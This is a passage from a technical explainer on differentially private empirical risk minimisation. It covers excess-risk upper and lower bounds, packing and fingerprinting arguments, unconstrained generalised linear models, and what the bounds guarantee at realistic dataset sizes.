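| Strongly convex | (ε, δ) | L²d log(1/δ)/(λε²n²) | Falls to a quarter | Doubles |
| Convex | Pure | LRd/(εn) | Halves | Doubles |
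| Strongly convex | Pure | L²d² log n/(λε²n²) | Falls to just over a quarter | Quadruples |

Apart from the log n in the last row, n and ε appear only as the product εn, as they do for a proportion. To keep the same excess risk with 100 times as many parameters, an analyst needs 10 times as many records under (ε, δ)-differential privacy and about 100 times as many under pure differential privacy.

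### The 2014 theorem and later improvements

Later papers usually compare their results with the 2014 theorem of Bassily and colleagues. The best earlier bound for convex losses with corners was of order √d/(ε√n), and the theorem improved it by a factor of √n, up to logarithmic factors. The same paper proves nearly matching lower bounds.

Their algorithm computes the gradient of one randomly chosen record at each step and takes n² steps. Because the choice is random, a given record has only a 1/n chance of affecting any one step, which reduces the privacy loss per step by a factor of about n. Strong composition over n² steps multiplies the loss by about √(n²) = n, so the total stays within the budget. The algorithm needs n² steps because optimisation error after T steps falls only as 1/√T, which reaches 1/n when T = n².

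Readers can easily misread the theorem, which gives the excess risk for convex losses as

LR log^(3/2)(n/δ) √(d log(1/δ)) / ε.

This bound has no n in the denominator because it applies to the summed loss. Dividing it by n gives the bound on the average loss. The paper's strongly convex bound has n in the denominator, which becomes n² after the same division.

The factor log^(3/2)(n/δ) is large in practice. At δ = 10⁻⁶, it is 94 for 1,000 records and 110 for 10,000. In *Private Non-smooth ERM and SCO in Subquadratic Steps*, Kulkarni, Lee and Liu trace it to two inefficiencies in the 2014 proof. Its composition rule led to more noise than necessary, and the proof used a convergence rate of log T/√T where 1/√T is possible.

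More precise privacy accounting and better optimisation methods removed the factor, first at a high computing cost for losses with corners:

- Wang and colleagues removed it for smooth convex losses, with a number of gradient computations not far above n.
- Bassily and colleagues removed it for losses with corners in 2019, but needed about n^4.5 gradient computations.
- Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, brought this down to n² with a simpler algorithm that keeps the step size constant.
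- Kulkarni and colleagues reduced it further, to about n^(3/2)/d^(1/8) + n²/d.

For 10,000 records and 10,000 parameters, ignoring constants, the last three figures are 10¹⁸, 10⁸ and about 330,000.

### Assumptions

The central bound requires a convex loss, a known Lipschitz constant, a bounded set of allowed parameters and a well-chosen step size. It holds for any number of records, but it is vacuous when it exceeds LR, because even a model chosen without looking at the data has an excess risk of at most LR.

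Only the accuracy proof uses convexity. The noise calculation depends on L alone, so noisy gradient descent is equally private for a nonconvex loss, as long as no gradient is longer than L.

An analyst who underestimates L adds too little noise and breaks the privacy guarantee, unless the algorithm clips each record's gradient. L can depend on the number of parameters. Nikolov considers logistic regression with an intercept and d features between 0 and 1, for which L can be as large as √(d + 1). The excess risk bound then grows in proportion to d instead of √d.

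The allowed set has to be bounded because otherwise there may be no best model. If all ten of the clinic's patients had returned, the logistic loss would keep falling as θ increased. The excess risk bound grows in proportion to the set's diameter R, but shrinking the set may exclude good models. Some papers, including Nikolov's notes, use R for the radius instead, which changes the constants by a factor of up to two.

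The step size in the derivation depends on L, R, d, n, T, ε and δ, but not on the records, so choosing it this way reveals nothing about them. If it is ten times too large or too small, the bound becomes about five times as large. Many analysts prefer to try several settings and keep the best, but that choice can reveal something about the data. To prevent this, Chaudhuri and colleagues train a model for each setting on a separate part of the data and choose among the models with a private random procedure. With five settings, each model gets at most a fifth of the records, which makes a bound proportional to 1/n at least five times as large. They acknowledge that this approach needs significantly more data in practice.

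Lowy and Razaviyayn note that the 2014 algorithm also requires ε to be at most 2√(log(1/δ)), which is 7.4 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Their method uses a different formula for the Gaussian noise and works for any positive ε.

### What the bound guarantees

If these conditions hold, the bound limits the expected excess training loss even on the worst possible dataset. A single run can exceed the bound, and the loss of accuracy may be much smaller on a more typical dataset.

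Excess empirical risk is measured against the best model in the allowed set. If even the best linear model fits the data poorly, a private linear model can have a small excess risk and still predict badly. Nikolov explains that minimising the number of wrong predictions is computationally hard, so analysts minimise logistic loss instead. A small excess in logistic loss does not guarantee an equally small increase in the number of wrong predictions.

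Bounding the loss on new data requires a further argument. Bassily and colleagues (2020) use the fact that excess population risk is, on average, at most the excess training loss plus the gap between the model's loss on new data and its training loss. The gap is small if the model is uniformly stable, meaning that replacing one training record hardly changes its loss on any record. Noisy gradient descent is uniformly stable if the analyst chooses the step size and the number of steps carefully.

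With this approach, Bassily and colleagues showed in 2019 that the lowest achievable excess population risk for convex losses is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

LR·(1/√n + √(d log(1/δ))/(εn)).

The 1/√n term comes from sampling, and the other term comes from privacy. Ignoring constants, the two are equal at about n = d log(1/δ)/ε², which is 138 records for ten parameters, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Above that size, sampling error is the larger part of the excess population risk, as it is for a proportion estimated from a large sample. Excess empirical risk has no crossover because non-private training could in principle reach the lowest training loss exactly.

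## Lower bounds: what no private algorithm can avoid

No private algorithm can avoid losing accuracy on small datasets, because the privacy guarantee limits how much an output can depend on a few records. A lower bound shows that every private algorithm, even one with unlimited computing time, has at least a certain amount of error on some dataset. For convex losses, the lower bounds match the upper bounds for noisy gradient descent and the exponential mechanism, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

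### Group privacy

Under pure differential privacy, changing k records multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^(kε), a property called group privacy. Setting k = n gives the factor of e^(εn) that keeps very small datasets from yielding useful proportions.

Small datasets are hard to tell apart even in the easiest case. Suppose an analyst knows that n yes/no records are either all 0 or all 1, and a private algorithm has to decide which. Let p be its success rate on whichever of the two datasets it handles worse. On the all-zeros dataset it answers "ones" with probability at most 1 − p. By group privacy, it answers "ones" on the all-ones dataset with probability at most e^(εn)(1 − p). That probability has to be at least p, so

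p ≤ e^(εn) / (1 + e^(εn)).

At ε = 0.1, the limit is 73% for 10 records, 99.3% for 50 and above 99.99% for 100. Without privacy, a single record would be enough to answer the question. The Laplace mechanism comes fairly close to the limit. An analyst who adds noise to the count and checks whether the result is above n/2 is right 70% of the time with 10 records and 99.7% of the time with 100.

Most tasks have more than two possible answers, which makes them harder. If each of K datasets has a different correct answer, and a private algorithm must be right at least half the time on each, then K can be at most 2e^(εn). With ten patients and ε = 0.1, K can be at most five, although ten yes/no records can form 1,024 different datasets.

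Group privacy weakens when δ is positive. Each additional changed record multiplies the accumulated δ term by e^ε and adds another δ, so after k changes the term is δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this exceeds 1 at 116 records, so group privacy guarantees nothing for groups of that size or larger. Vadhan identifies this weakening as one source of the extra power of (ε, δ)-differential privacy. It also means that lower bounds for (ε, δ)-differential privacy need a different proof.

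### From training a model to estimating averages

Bassily and colleagues proved the main lower bounds for convex losses in 2014. On the worst dataset, the excess empirical risk is at least a constant times

- LR·min(1, d/(εn)) under pure differential privacy,
- LR·min(1, √d/(εn)) under (ε, δ)-differential privacy with δ well below 1/n.

On the worst dataset, an algorithm's excess risk is at least as large as these lower bounds with probability at least 1/2 under pure differential privacy and at least 1/3 under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, so the losses are not just the result of an unlucky draw of the noise.

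The proof uses a simple loss, −θ·x, where x is a record and θ is the parameter vector. Each record is a vector of d numbers, each either 1/√d or −1/√d, so its length is 1. The parameter vector can have any length up to 1, and the loss is low when θ points in the same direction as x. The average loss is −θ·q, where q is the average record, so the best model θ* is q scaled to length 1. Finding θ* therefore means finding the direction of q, which is a list of d averages.

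The excess risk of any other model is

‖q‖(1 − θ·θ*) ≥ ½‖q‖·‖θ − θ*‖².

A private model with small excess risk must therefore lie close to θ*. In the datasets the proof uses, the length of q is known almost exactly in advance, so multiplying the private model by that length gives an estimate of q without weakening the privacy guarantee. So if no private algorithm can estimate the d averages accurately, none can train this model accurately either.

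The loss is linear, so it is convex and smooth, and assuming smoothness therefore does not avoid the lower bound. Strong convexity does change the rate. With the loss ½‖θ − x‖², the best model is q and the excess risk is ½‖θ − q‖². Squaring the error in the averages gives lower bounds of order min(1, d²/(εn)²) for pure differential privacy and min(1, d/(εn)²) for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. These match the upper bounds when λ is a fixed fraction of its largest possible value, 2L/R. For smaller λ, the upper and lower bounds can differ by a factor of up to about L/(λR).

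### Packing

To show that averages are hard to estimate under pure differential privacy, Bassily and colleagues construct many datasets whose averages are far apart. They choose 2^(d/2) possible records, each at least 1/8 away from all the others, and form one dataset from n copies of each. An estimate within 1/16 of the true average then identifies the dataset.

Under group privacy, an algorithm can tell apart at most 2e^(εn) datasets with a success rate of one half. Accurate estimates therefore require 2e^(εn) ≥ 2^(d/2), so n must be at least about 0.35d/ε. With 100 parameters, the minimum is 34 records at ε = 1 and 340 at ε = 0.1.

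For larger n, the proof keeps n* = d/(20ε) identical records and fills the rest of the dataset with pairs of records that cancel out. This multiplies the average by n*/n. If an algorithm estimated the smaller average too accurately, scaling up its output would solve the original problem, so the error must be at least n*/(16n), or d/(320εn).

The constant in the lower bound is small. For d = 100 parameters and n = 1,000 records at ε = 1, the proof guarantees only that the error is at least 0.0003. The bound establishes how the unavoidable error grows with d and shrinks with n, but it is a poor guide to the error an analyst should expect.

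### Fingerprinting

Lower bounds under (ε, δ)-differential privacy rest on the fact that accurate averages reveal whose records went into them. The lecture notes *Lower Bounds for Query Release* (Smith and Ullman, 2021) describe a simple attack. Suppose n people answer d questions, each answer is +1 or −1 at random, and a statistical office publishes the average answer to each question. An attacker who knows one person's answers multiplies each by the corresponding published average and adds up the products.

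If the person is not in the dataset, the sum is zero on average. If the person is in it, each of their answers shifts the matching average by 1/n in its own direction, so the sum is d/n on average. In both cases the standard deviation is about √(d/n). With 10,000 answers from each of 100 people, the sum is around 100 for participants and around 0 for everyone else, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the attacker will almost never be wrong.

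Noise with standard deviation σ on each average adds about σ√d to the spread of the sum, so σ has to be about √d/n to hide a shift of d/n. In the example, σ would have to be about 1, while the averages themselves are typically about 0.1. With 10,000 people, noise of 0.01 would be enough. Attacks of this kind work on real data. According to Vadhan, they led the US National Institutes of Health to take summary statistics of some genomic datasets offline.

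This attack shows only that adding too little noise is unsafe. To cover every possible algorithm, theorists borrowed fingerprinting codes from work on film piracy. A distributor films two slightly different versions of each scene and gives each customer a different combination, so each copy carries its own code of 0s and 1s. If some customers splice their copies together, the pirated copy must still match theirs wherever they all agree. With a secure code, the distributor can almost always trace a pirated copy to one of the pirates and almost never accuses anyone else. Such a code for n customers needs about n² scenes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

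Vadhan explains how such a code rules out accurate private averages. Suppose an algorithm with ε = 1 and δ = 1/(10n) could compute d averages of 0s and 1s, each with error below 1/2.

1. Generate codes for n + 1 customers and give the algorithm all but one of them as its dataset.
2. Round each private average to 0 or 1. If all n codes have a 1 in some scene, the true average is 1 and so is the rounded one. The rounded list is therefore a possible pirated copy.
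3. The tracing method almost always names one of the n customers, so it must name some particular customer with probability at least 1/(2n).
4. Replace that customer's code in the dataset with the one left out. By differential privacy, the tracing method still names the same customer with probability at least (1/(2n) − 1/(10n))/e, or about 0.15/n.
5. That customer is now innocent, and a secure code accuses innocent customers far less often.

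The contradiction means that no such algorithm exists once d reaches about n², or equivalently when n is below about √d. An error of 1/2 is trivial, since an analyst can get it by answering 1/2 to every question. A smaller ε raises the required number of records to about √d/ε. For larger datasets, adding records that cancel out, as in the packing proof, gives a lower bound on the error of order √d/(εn).

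Fingerprinting also limits how well private algorithms can answer huge numbers of counting questions. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* shows that answering an arbitrary set of m questions to within error α can require about √d·log m/(α²ε) records, where each record has d bits and m is much larger than nd. Private multiplicative weights needs about that many records, so it is close to optimal. Related constructions limit how small a private algorithm can make the gradient of a nonconvex loss.

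### The threshold at about √d/ε records

Every allowed model has an excess risk of at most LR, so a lower bound cannot exceed LR. Below about √d/ε records, or d/ε under pure differential privacy, the lower bound stays at a constant fraction of LR. With so few records, no private method can guarantee an excess risk that is a negligible fraction of LR on every dataset. The table gives these thresholds, ignoring constants.

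| Parameters d | ε | Threshold under pure privacy, d/ε | Threshold under (ε, δ), √d/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |

Well below the threshold, a private model may do barely better than one that ignores the data. For example, with the linear loss and d = 1,000, a dataset might consist of ten copies of one randomly chosen record x. The model θ = 0, which uses no data, has an excess risk of 1. To reduce the excess risk to 0.8, a model needs θ·x to be at least 0.2.

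If an algorithm ran on some fixed dataset unrelated to x, its output would reach 0.2 with probability at most e^(−20), by a standard inequality for sums of random signs. Under pure differential privacy with ε = 1, replacing that dataset with the ten copies of x raises this probability by a factor of at most e^10, to at most e^(−10), or about 0.005%. So for at least one x, the private model almost always has an excess risk above 0.8. With 100 copies, the factor could be as large as e^100, and this argument would no longer rule out a good model.

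### Worst-case datasets

The lower bounds concern the worst dataset for each algorithm, and a real dataset may be much easier. With the linear loss, the excess risk of any model is at most 2‖q‖. If the records nearly cancel out, q is close to zero and all models have almost the same loss, so even a randomly chosen one is nearly optimal. A hospital with fewer than √d/ε records may therefore still train a useful private model, but it lacks an accuracy guarantee that covers every dataset it might have had.

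The 2014 proof also depends on the limit on the length of θ. Without that limit, the loss −θ·q has no minimum, because lengthening θ in the direction of q always lowers the loss. Many analysts fit models without such a limit, and for an important class of these models the number of parameters matters much less.

### Generalised linear models without a constraint

In a generalised linear model, the loss on a record depends on the parameters only through θ·x, where x is the record's list of features. Linear regression, logistic regression and support vector machines all have this form. Song, Steinke and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, proved that for convex losses of this kind, unconstrained noisy gradient descent has an expected excess empirical risk of at most

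L‖θ*‖·√(1 + 2r·log(1/δ)) / (εn).

Here r is the rank of the data, the number of independent directions among the feature vectors. The algorithm starts at θ = 0, and ‖θ*‖ is the length of the best model's component along those directions.

The number of parameters, d, drops out of the bound because each record's gradient is a multiple of x, so all the gradients lie in the r directions that the data span. Noise in the other directions moves θ but changes no prediction on the training records. In the proof for noisy gradient descent, the noise therefore contributes rσ² instead of dσ². This argument would fail if θ were constrained, because noise in the other directions makes θ longer, and pulling it back into the allowed set also shrinks the part that affects predictions.

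Suppose 1,000 records have a million features each but span only 20 directions, so r = 20. With L = ‖θ*‖ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 0.024. Replacing r with a million would give 5.3, which is useless because θ = 0 already has an excess risk of at most 1.

The rank cannot exceed n, so the bound is at most about L‖θ*‖·√(2 log(1/δ)/n)/ε for any number of parameters, but this limit still grows as n shrinks. For 1,000 records with ε = 1, it is 0.17. For 100 records with ε = 0.1, it is 5.3, again worse than θ = 0.

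Song and colleagues also proved a lower bound that matches theirs up to a factor of √log(1/δ). They used the loss |θ·x − y|, which has a minimum even without a constraint, and a fingerprinting argument. The lower bound covers only certain combinations of rank and ‖θ*‖, with r no larger than εn. Arora, Bassily and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Generalized Linear Models Revisited*, extended it to all ranks and found a better algorithm for high ranks. For excess population risk, they showed that the best possible privacy term is, up to logarithms, of order

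L‖θ*‖·min(1/√(εn), √r/(εn)).

With 100 records of rank 100 and ε = 0.1, this lowers the privacy term from 1 to 0.32, ignoring constants and taking L‖θ*‖ = 1. When the rank is above εn, the privacy term is 1/√ε times the sampling term, L‖θ*‖/√n. At ε = 0.1, it is about three times as large, whether n is 100 or 10,000. Collecting more records reduces both terms, but their ratio stays the same as long as the rank remains above εn.

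Squared error is not Lipschitz when θ is unbounded, and its rate is different. For smooth, nonnegative losses like this one, Arora and colleagues obtain a privacy term of order min(1/(εn)^(2/3), √d/(εn)) when the size of the best model is fixed, and a nearly matching lower bound. The first expression is smaller when d is above about (εn)^(2/3), which is 100 for 1,000 records at ε = 1. One of their algorithms reaches this rate by randomly compressing the features to about (εn)^(2/3) dimensions before training.

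### Unconstrained problems in general

Removing the constraint does not help for convex losses in general. In *The Power of Sampling*, Lee, Liu and Lu (2021) proved a lower bound for unconstrained convex problems that is as strong as the √d bound, which Song and colleagues had suggested fails for every such problem.

They start from a loss that is hard to minimise privately on a bounded set K and extend it to all parameter values. For a point θ outside K, the extended loss is the smallest value of

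ℓ(y) + L‖θ − y‖

over all points y in K. The extended loss is still convex, has the same Lipschitz constant and agrees with the original inside K. Moving an outside point to the nearest point of K never raises the loss. If a private algorithm did well on the unconstrained problem, an analyst could move its output into K, at no cost in privacy, and do equally well on the constrained problem. The original lower bound rules that out.

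For ε up to 1 and suitably small δ, the resulting lower bound is of order

L‖θ*‖·min(1, √(d log(1/δ))/(εn)).

It includes the factor √log(1/δ) that was missing from the 2014 result, so it matches noisy gradient descent up to a constant.

The extended loss depends on the distance from θ to K, which can change in any of the d directions. It is therefore not a generalised linear model, and its gradients can leave the span of the data. Lee and colleagues conclude that avoiding the √d rate requires both an unconstrained problem and gradients confined, at least approximately, to a few directions. Low rank alone is not enough when the parameter set is bounded. The hard datasets in the 2014 proof contain only about √d/ε distinct records, so their rank is far below d when d is large, but the excess risk still grows as √d.

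## What the convex bounds say at a given dataset size

The bounds for convex losses hold for any number of records, even ten. A bound of order √(d log(1/δ))/(εn) means that the excess risk is at most C times this formula for every n, where C is a fixed constant. Most papers leave out C, and without it nobody can calculate the guarantee for a given dataset size. The main bounds on excess empirical risk are of this kind, so they cover small datasets. The claim that theory covers only very large training sets is true of limit theorems, which describe what happens as n grows without end and guarantee nothing at any particular n.

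### The training-loss bounds in numbers

The table uses L = R = 1, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁷ and a leading constant of one. Because L = R = 1, no model can have an excess risk above 1. The entries labeled "2014" use the theorem of Bassily and colleagues, divided by n to give the average loss. Those labeled "Sharper" use √(d log(1/δ))/(εn), which later work reached by removing the factor log^(3/2)(n/δ).

| Records n | d = 10, 2014 | d = 10, sharper | d = 1,000,000, 2014 | d = 1,000,000, sharper |
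|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.13 | 3,800 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.013 | 440 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.0013 | 51 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.018 | 0.00013 | 5.8 | 0.040 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0021 | 0.000013 | 0.66 | 0.0040 |

A bound of 1 or more gives no useful guarantee. With ten parameters, the 2014 bound drops below 1 at about 1,400 records and the sharper bound at 13. With a million parameters, the thresholds are about 640,000 and 4,000 records. The logarithmic factor hardly matters when comparing growth rates, but with ten parameters it determines whether a clinic with 1,000 patients has any guarantee.

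The true constants are larger than one. The derivation of noisy gradient descent gives a constant of 4 for ε up to 1, so the sharper bound becomes informative at 51 records for ten parameters and at 16,000 for a million. For pure differential privacy, the 2014 analysis of the exponential mechanism also has explicit constants. They imply an expected excess risk of at most

8((d + 1) ln 3 + 1) / (εn),

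which drops below 1 at 105 records for ten parameters and at 8.8 million for a million.

Even a bound with the right constant can be far above the actual excess risk, because it covers the worst loss function and the worst dataset. For example, averaging 100 numbers between 0 and 1 is a convex problem with d = L = R = 1. With a constant of 4, the bound is 0.16, but the Laplace mechanism's expected excess risk is 0.0001. A vacuous bound is not evidence that private training will fail on a given dataset. For a million parameters at ε = 1, the lower bounds rule out a useful general guarantee only below about 1,000 records.

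### From training loss to new data

These figures all concern loss on the training records, not on new data. The model that fits the training records best may have overfitted, as the clinic's non-private model did. In a more extreme case, a linear model with at least as many independent features as there are patients can fit any set of labels exactly, even labels assigned by coin flips. With such random labels, its training error is zero, but it predicts new patients' labels no better than chance. A private algorithm could satisfy a perfect bound on training loss by returning this model.

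One remedy is to bound the largest gap between training loss and population loss over all allowed models. This works well for generalised linear models. For convex losses in general, the gap can be of order √(d/n), which does not shrink if d grows in proportion to n. Bassily and colleagues improved on this in 2014 with a bound on excess population risk of order d^(1/4)/√n for ε around 1. With 10,000 parameters and 10,000 records, that is 0.1, ten times the non-private rate of 1/√n.

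In 2019, Bassily and colleagues reached the best possible rate by tracking how stable noisy gradient descent is. For T steps of size η on random batches, they bound the expected excess population risk by

M²/(2ηT) + (ηL²/2)·(1 + 16Td log(1/δ)/(n²ε²)) + L²ηT/n,

where M is the radius of the allowed set, or R/2 for a ball centred at zero. The first two terms bound the excess training loss, including the effect of the privacy noise. The last term limits overfitting. It grows with the number of steps, because each step gives a single record another chance to influence the model. Choosing T as the smaller of n/8 and ε²n²/(32d log(1/δ)), with η = M/(L√T), gives a bound of

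10LM · max(1/√n, √(d log(1/δ))/(εn)).

For ten parameters and 1,000 records, the algorithm takes 125 steps and the bound is 0.16.

This theorem applies at finite n and has a known constant, but it requires a sufficiently smooth loss, an ε of at most 1 and a δ of at most 1/n². A δ of 10⁻⁷ is therefore too large once n exceeds 3,162. With 100,000 records, δ can be at most 10⁻¹⁰, and lowering it from 10⁻⁷ to that value makes the privacy term 20% larger. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference, where Bassily and colleagues published the paper, called the restriction on δ crude and questioned whether it fitted their claim to cover the settings most common in practice.

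Feldman, Koren and Talwar's *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) gives algorithms that achieve the same rate with about one gradient computation per record, whereas the 2019 algorithm could need about √n per record. One of them divides the records into groups of n/2, n/4, n/8 and so on. It makes one pass over the first group, averages the points it visits and adds Gaussian noise to the average. It then repeats this on the next group, starting from the noisy average, with a quarter of the step size and a quarter of the noise. The early noise can be large because the early phases only need to bring the model to roughly the right region, and later phases refine the result. Each record belongs to only one group, so the privacy losses do not accumulate across phases.

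Su, Hu and Wang (2024), in *Faster Rates of Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, restate the guarantee for this algorithm as

10LD · (1/√n + √(d log(1/δ))/(εn)),

where D is a cap on the distance from the starting point to the best parameters. It allows ε up to 2 log(1/δ), or 32 at δ = 10⁻⁷, and it requires n to be "sufficiently large". That phrase sounds like an admission that the theory needs big datasets, but it only means that the step size must not exceed 1/β, where β is the smoothness constant. For logistic regression with feature vectors of length at most 1 and D at most 1, even a single record meets the condition.

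If training starts at the centre of the allowed set, D = 1/2. The guarantee is then 0.22 both for ten parameters with 1,000 records and for a million parameters with 100,000 records. The next table shows how many records each guarantee requires for an excess risk of 0.1, with constants included and ε = 1. The (ε, δ) rows use δ = 10⁻⁷, and the last row assumes a smooth loss.

| Guarantee | d = 10 | d = 1,000,000 |
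|---|---|---|
| Training loss, (ε, δ), noisy gradient descent | 508 | 161,000 |
| Training loss, pure, exponential mechanism | 1,050 | 88 million |
| New data, (ε, δ), training in phases | 3,660 | 224,000 |

The convex theory covers a model with ten parameters once the dataset has a few hundred or a few thousand records, so it applies to datasets of ordinary size. For a model with a million parameters, the dataset must have hundreds of thousands of records.

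Extra assumptions can give faster rates, but larger constants may cancel the benefit on small datasets. Su and colleagues show that for strongly convex losses whose best possible value is close to zero, the sampling term can fall as 1/n^τ for any τ above 1, instead of 1/n. The coefficient of that term is 2^(2τ² + 4τ), which is 65,536 at τ = 2. If the other constants are one, 65,536/n² is smaller than 1/n only when the dataset has more than 65,536 records.

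### What "privacy for free" means

*Private Empirical Risk Minimization Beyond the Worst Case* describes privacy as free when the privacy risk is asymptotically no larger than the generalisation error. For convex losses, the privacy term of the population rate is no larger than the sampling term once the number of records reaches n = d log(1/δ)/ε², where d is the number of parameters. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, n is about 160 for ten parameters and 16 million for a million parameters. With ε = 0.1, both figures are 100 times as large.

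The phrase describes large datasets because the privacy term falls faster than the sampling term as n grows. The ratio of the privacy term to the sampling term is √(crossover/n), where the crossover is the number of records at which the two terms are equal. At a tenth of the crossover, the privacy term is about three times the sampling term. At the crossover, the bound is twice what it would be without privacy. The privacy term is 32% of the sampling term at ten times the crossover and 10% at a hundred times. Its effect shrinks more slowly than that of the noise in a proportion, because the two terms of this bound add directly, whereas for a proportion the variances add.

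For strongly convex losses, the sampling term is of order 1/n and the privacy term is of order d log(1/δ)/(ε²n²). The two terms are equal at the same dataset size as for general convex losses, but above that size the privacy term is a smaller fraction of the sampling term. At ten times that size, it is 10% of the sampling term, ignoring constants.

Feldman and colleagues write that privacy adds nothing to the excess loss when d is at most n. That is correct for growth rates with ε held fixed. But at d = n, the privacy term in the formula is √log(1/δ)/ε times the sampling term. With δ = 10⁻⁷, it is four times as large at ε = 1 and 40 times as large at ε = 0.1. The dataset size at which the two terms are equal is also uncertain, because the upper and lower bounds match only up to constants. If the true constant on the privacy term is twice the one on the sampling term, that dataset size is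 four times as large.

The shape of the allowed set can lower the crossover. *Private Empirical Risk Minimization Beyond the Worst Case* replaces √d in the training-loss bound with the Gaussian width of the set. This width is the average, over random vectors of independent standard normal numbers, of the vector's largest inner product with any allowed θ. For a million parameters, the width is about √d = 1,000 if the set is a ball of radius 1. It is about 5 if the absolute values of the parameters can sum to at most 1, as in the sparse regression method called the lasso. With L = 1, 1,000 records, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁷ and the leading constant set to one, the bound is about 23 for the ball and 0.12 for the lasso set.

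The same paper estimates how large n must be for privacy to add negligible error in these two cases, using the generalisation bounds known at the time. For the ball, n had to be much larger than d², which is 10¹² for a million parameters. The 2019 result reduced this requirement to the order of d. For the lasso with squared error and bounded data, n has to be much larger than (log d)³, which is about 2,600 for a million parameters. On a small dataset, a restriction that suits the data can therefore improve accuracy more than a better training algorithm can, though the lasso's restriction helps only if some sparse model predicts well.

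### When parameters grow in step with records

Rates with unknown constants are least informative when the number of parameters, d, is a fixed fraction or multiple of the number of records, n. *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime* (Dwork, Tankala and Zhang, 2024) uses linear regression as an example. The best earlier guarantee requires d/α² + d/(αε) records for an error of α, up to constants and logarithmic factors. If n is fixed at 5d, for example, this implies only that α is below some unknown constant. A model that always outputs zero also has an error below a constant, so the guarantee doesn't show that private training does any better than that model.

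They therefore calculated the error itself, including its constant, in the limit where n and d grow together and d/n approaches a fixed ratio γ. The formulas cover output perturbation, objective perturbation and a version of noisy gradient descent with a fixed number of steps. For objective perturbation they come from a small system of equations that usually needs a computer, but a limiting case of linear regression has a simple solution. Let s² be the variance of the random error in the labels and ν the size of the random tilt that the algorithm adds to the objective. As the penalty on large parameters approaches zero and the loss approaches squared error, the average squared error per parameter approaches

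γs²/(1 − γ) + γ²ν²/(1 − γ)³ when γ < 1.

The first term is the error without privacy, and the second is the error added by the tilt. When γ is small, the second term falls as 1/n² for a fixed d. It grows sharply as n falls towards d, and the private error is infinite when there are fewer records than parameters. The mean squared error on the training records instead approaches (1 − γ)s² + γ²ν²/(1 − γ) when n is above d and γν²/(γ − 1) when n is below d. The table gives the values of these formulas at s = ν = 0.2, with true parameters whose squares average 1.

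| Records per parameter | Parameter error, no privacy | Parameter error, with tilt | Training error, no privacy | Training error, with tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 1.25 | 0.16 | 3.4 | 0.008 | 0.136 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | Infinite | 0 | 0.080 |

With ten records per parameter, the tilt raises the parameter error by 12%, and with two it triples the error. With 1.25, the private model is worse than a model that sets every parameter to zero, which has an error of 1. The earlier rates can't distinguish these cases because n is proportional to d in all of them. The last column shows that more data can increase the private training loss, which rises as n approaches d from below and falls once n is well above d, while the training loss without privacy has no such peak.

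The figures show the shape of the accuracy loss but not its size at a realistic ε. The privacy guarantee requires both a positive penalty and a cap on the slope of the loss function, so it disappears in the limiting case but remains in the full equations. Dwork and colleagues checked the full equations against the mean of 100 simulations on datasets in which n times d was 1,000, such as 100 records with ten features. Some of those simulations used ν = 0.2 with a slope of up to 10, for which their privacy loss formula gives an ε above 1,000. These runs test the accuracy formula on small datasets but don't show how much accuracy would be lost there at a useful level of privacy.

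The privacy guarantee in these results holds at every n and for any records of bounded length, but the accuracy formulas require random data from a linear or logistic model and are exact only in the limit. Within that setting, they show that objective perturbation is not always better than output perturbation, contrary to what earlier bounds suggested. For many privacy levels, the better choice depends on d/n.

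### A rate for private linear regression

Bombari, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Private Linear Regression with Optimal Rates*, obtained a simpler answer for noisy gradient descent that uses each record once. They measure privacy by a number ρ from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which converts to ε = ρ²/2 + ρ√(2 log(1/δ)). At δ = 10⁻⁷, ρ = 1 corresponds to ε of about 6.2, and ε = 1 to ρ of about 0.17. For well-conditioned data, meaning that the features vary by similar amounts in every direction, the excess population risk is of order

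γ + γ²/ρ²,

and they prove that no private algorithm can improve on this rate.

The privacy and sampling terms are equal when γ = ρ², which is about 33 records per feature at ε = 1. With ten records per feature, the privacy term is about three times the sampling term. Under the general convex rate, the two terms are equal at log(1/δ)/ε², or 16 records per parameter. Both figures leave out unknown constants, so the twofold difference between them means little.

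Earlier bounds for this problem had the same form but with extra powers of log n, which made them vacuous when n is proportional to d. The extra powers came from how the algorithms clipped gradients. Clipping complicates the proofs, so earlier analyses set the clipping threshold so high that the algorithm almost never clips. In one of them, the threshold exceeds the typical gradient by a factor of order (log n)³, which is about 330 at n = 1,000. The privacy noise is proportional to the threshold, so it increases by the same factor. Bombari and colleagues instead analyse thresholds comparable to or below the typical gradient, which had worked better in earlier experiments.

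The proof replaces the random path of training with a set of differential equations. One part lowers the risk towards its minimum. Another raises it in proportion to γ, because each step uses a single random record, and a third raises it in proportion to γ², because of the privacy noise. The real risk differs from the equations' solution by at most order (log n)²/√n.

With a constant of one, that error term is 1.5 at n = 1,000 and 0.85 at n = 10,000. In the paper's simulations, a model that outputs zero has an excess risk of only 0.5, so the theorem would give no useful guarantee at either size. The simulations used 10, 100 and 1,000 features with ten records per feature, at ρ = 1, and the paper reports that the actual risk is already close to the predicted curve at moderate sizes. The formula therefore works on much smaller datasets than the proof covers, at least for simulated Gaussian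 data.

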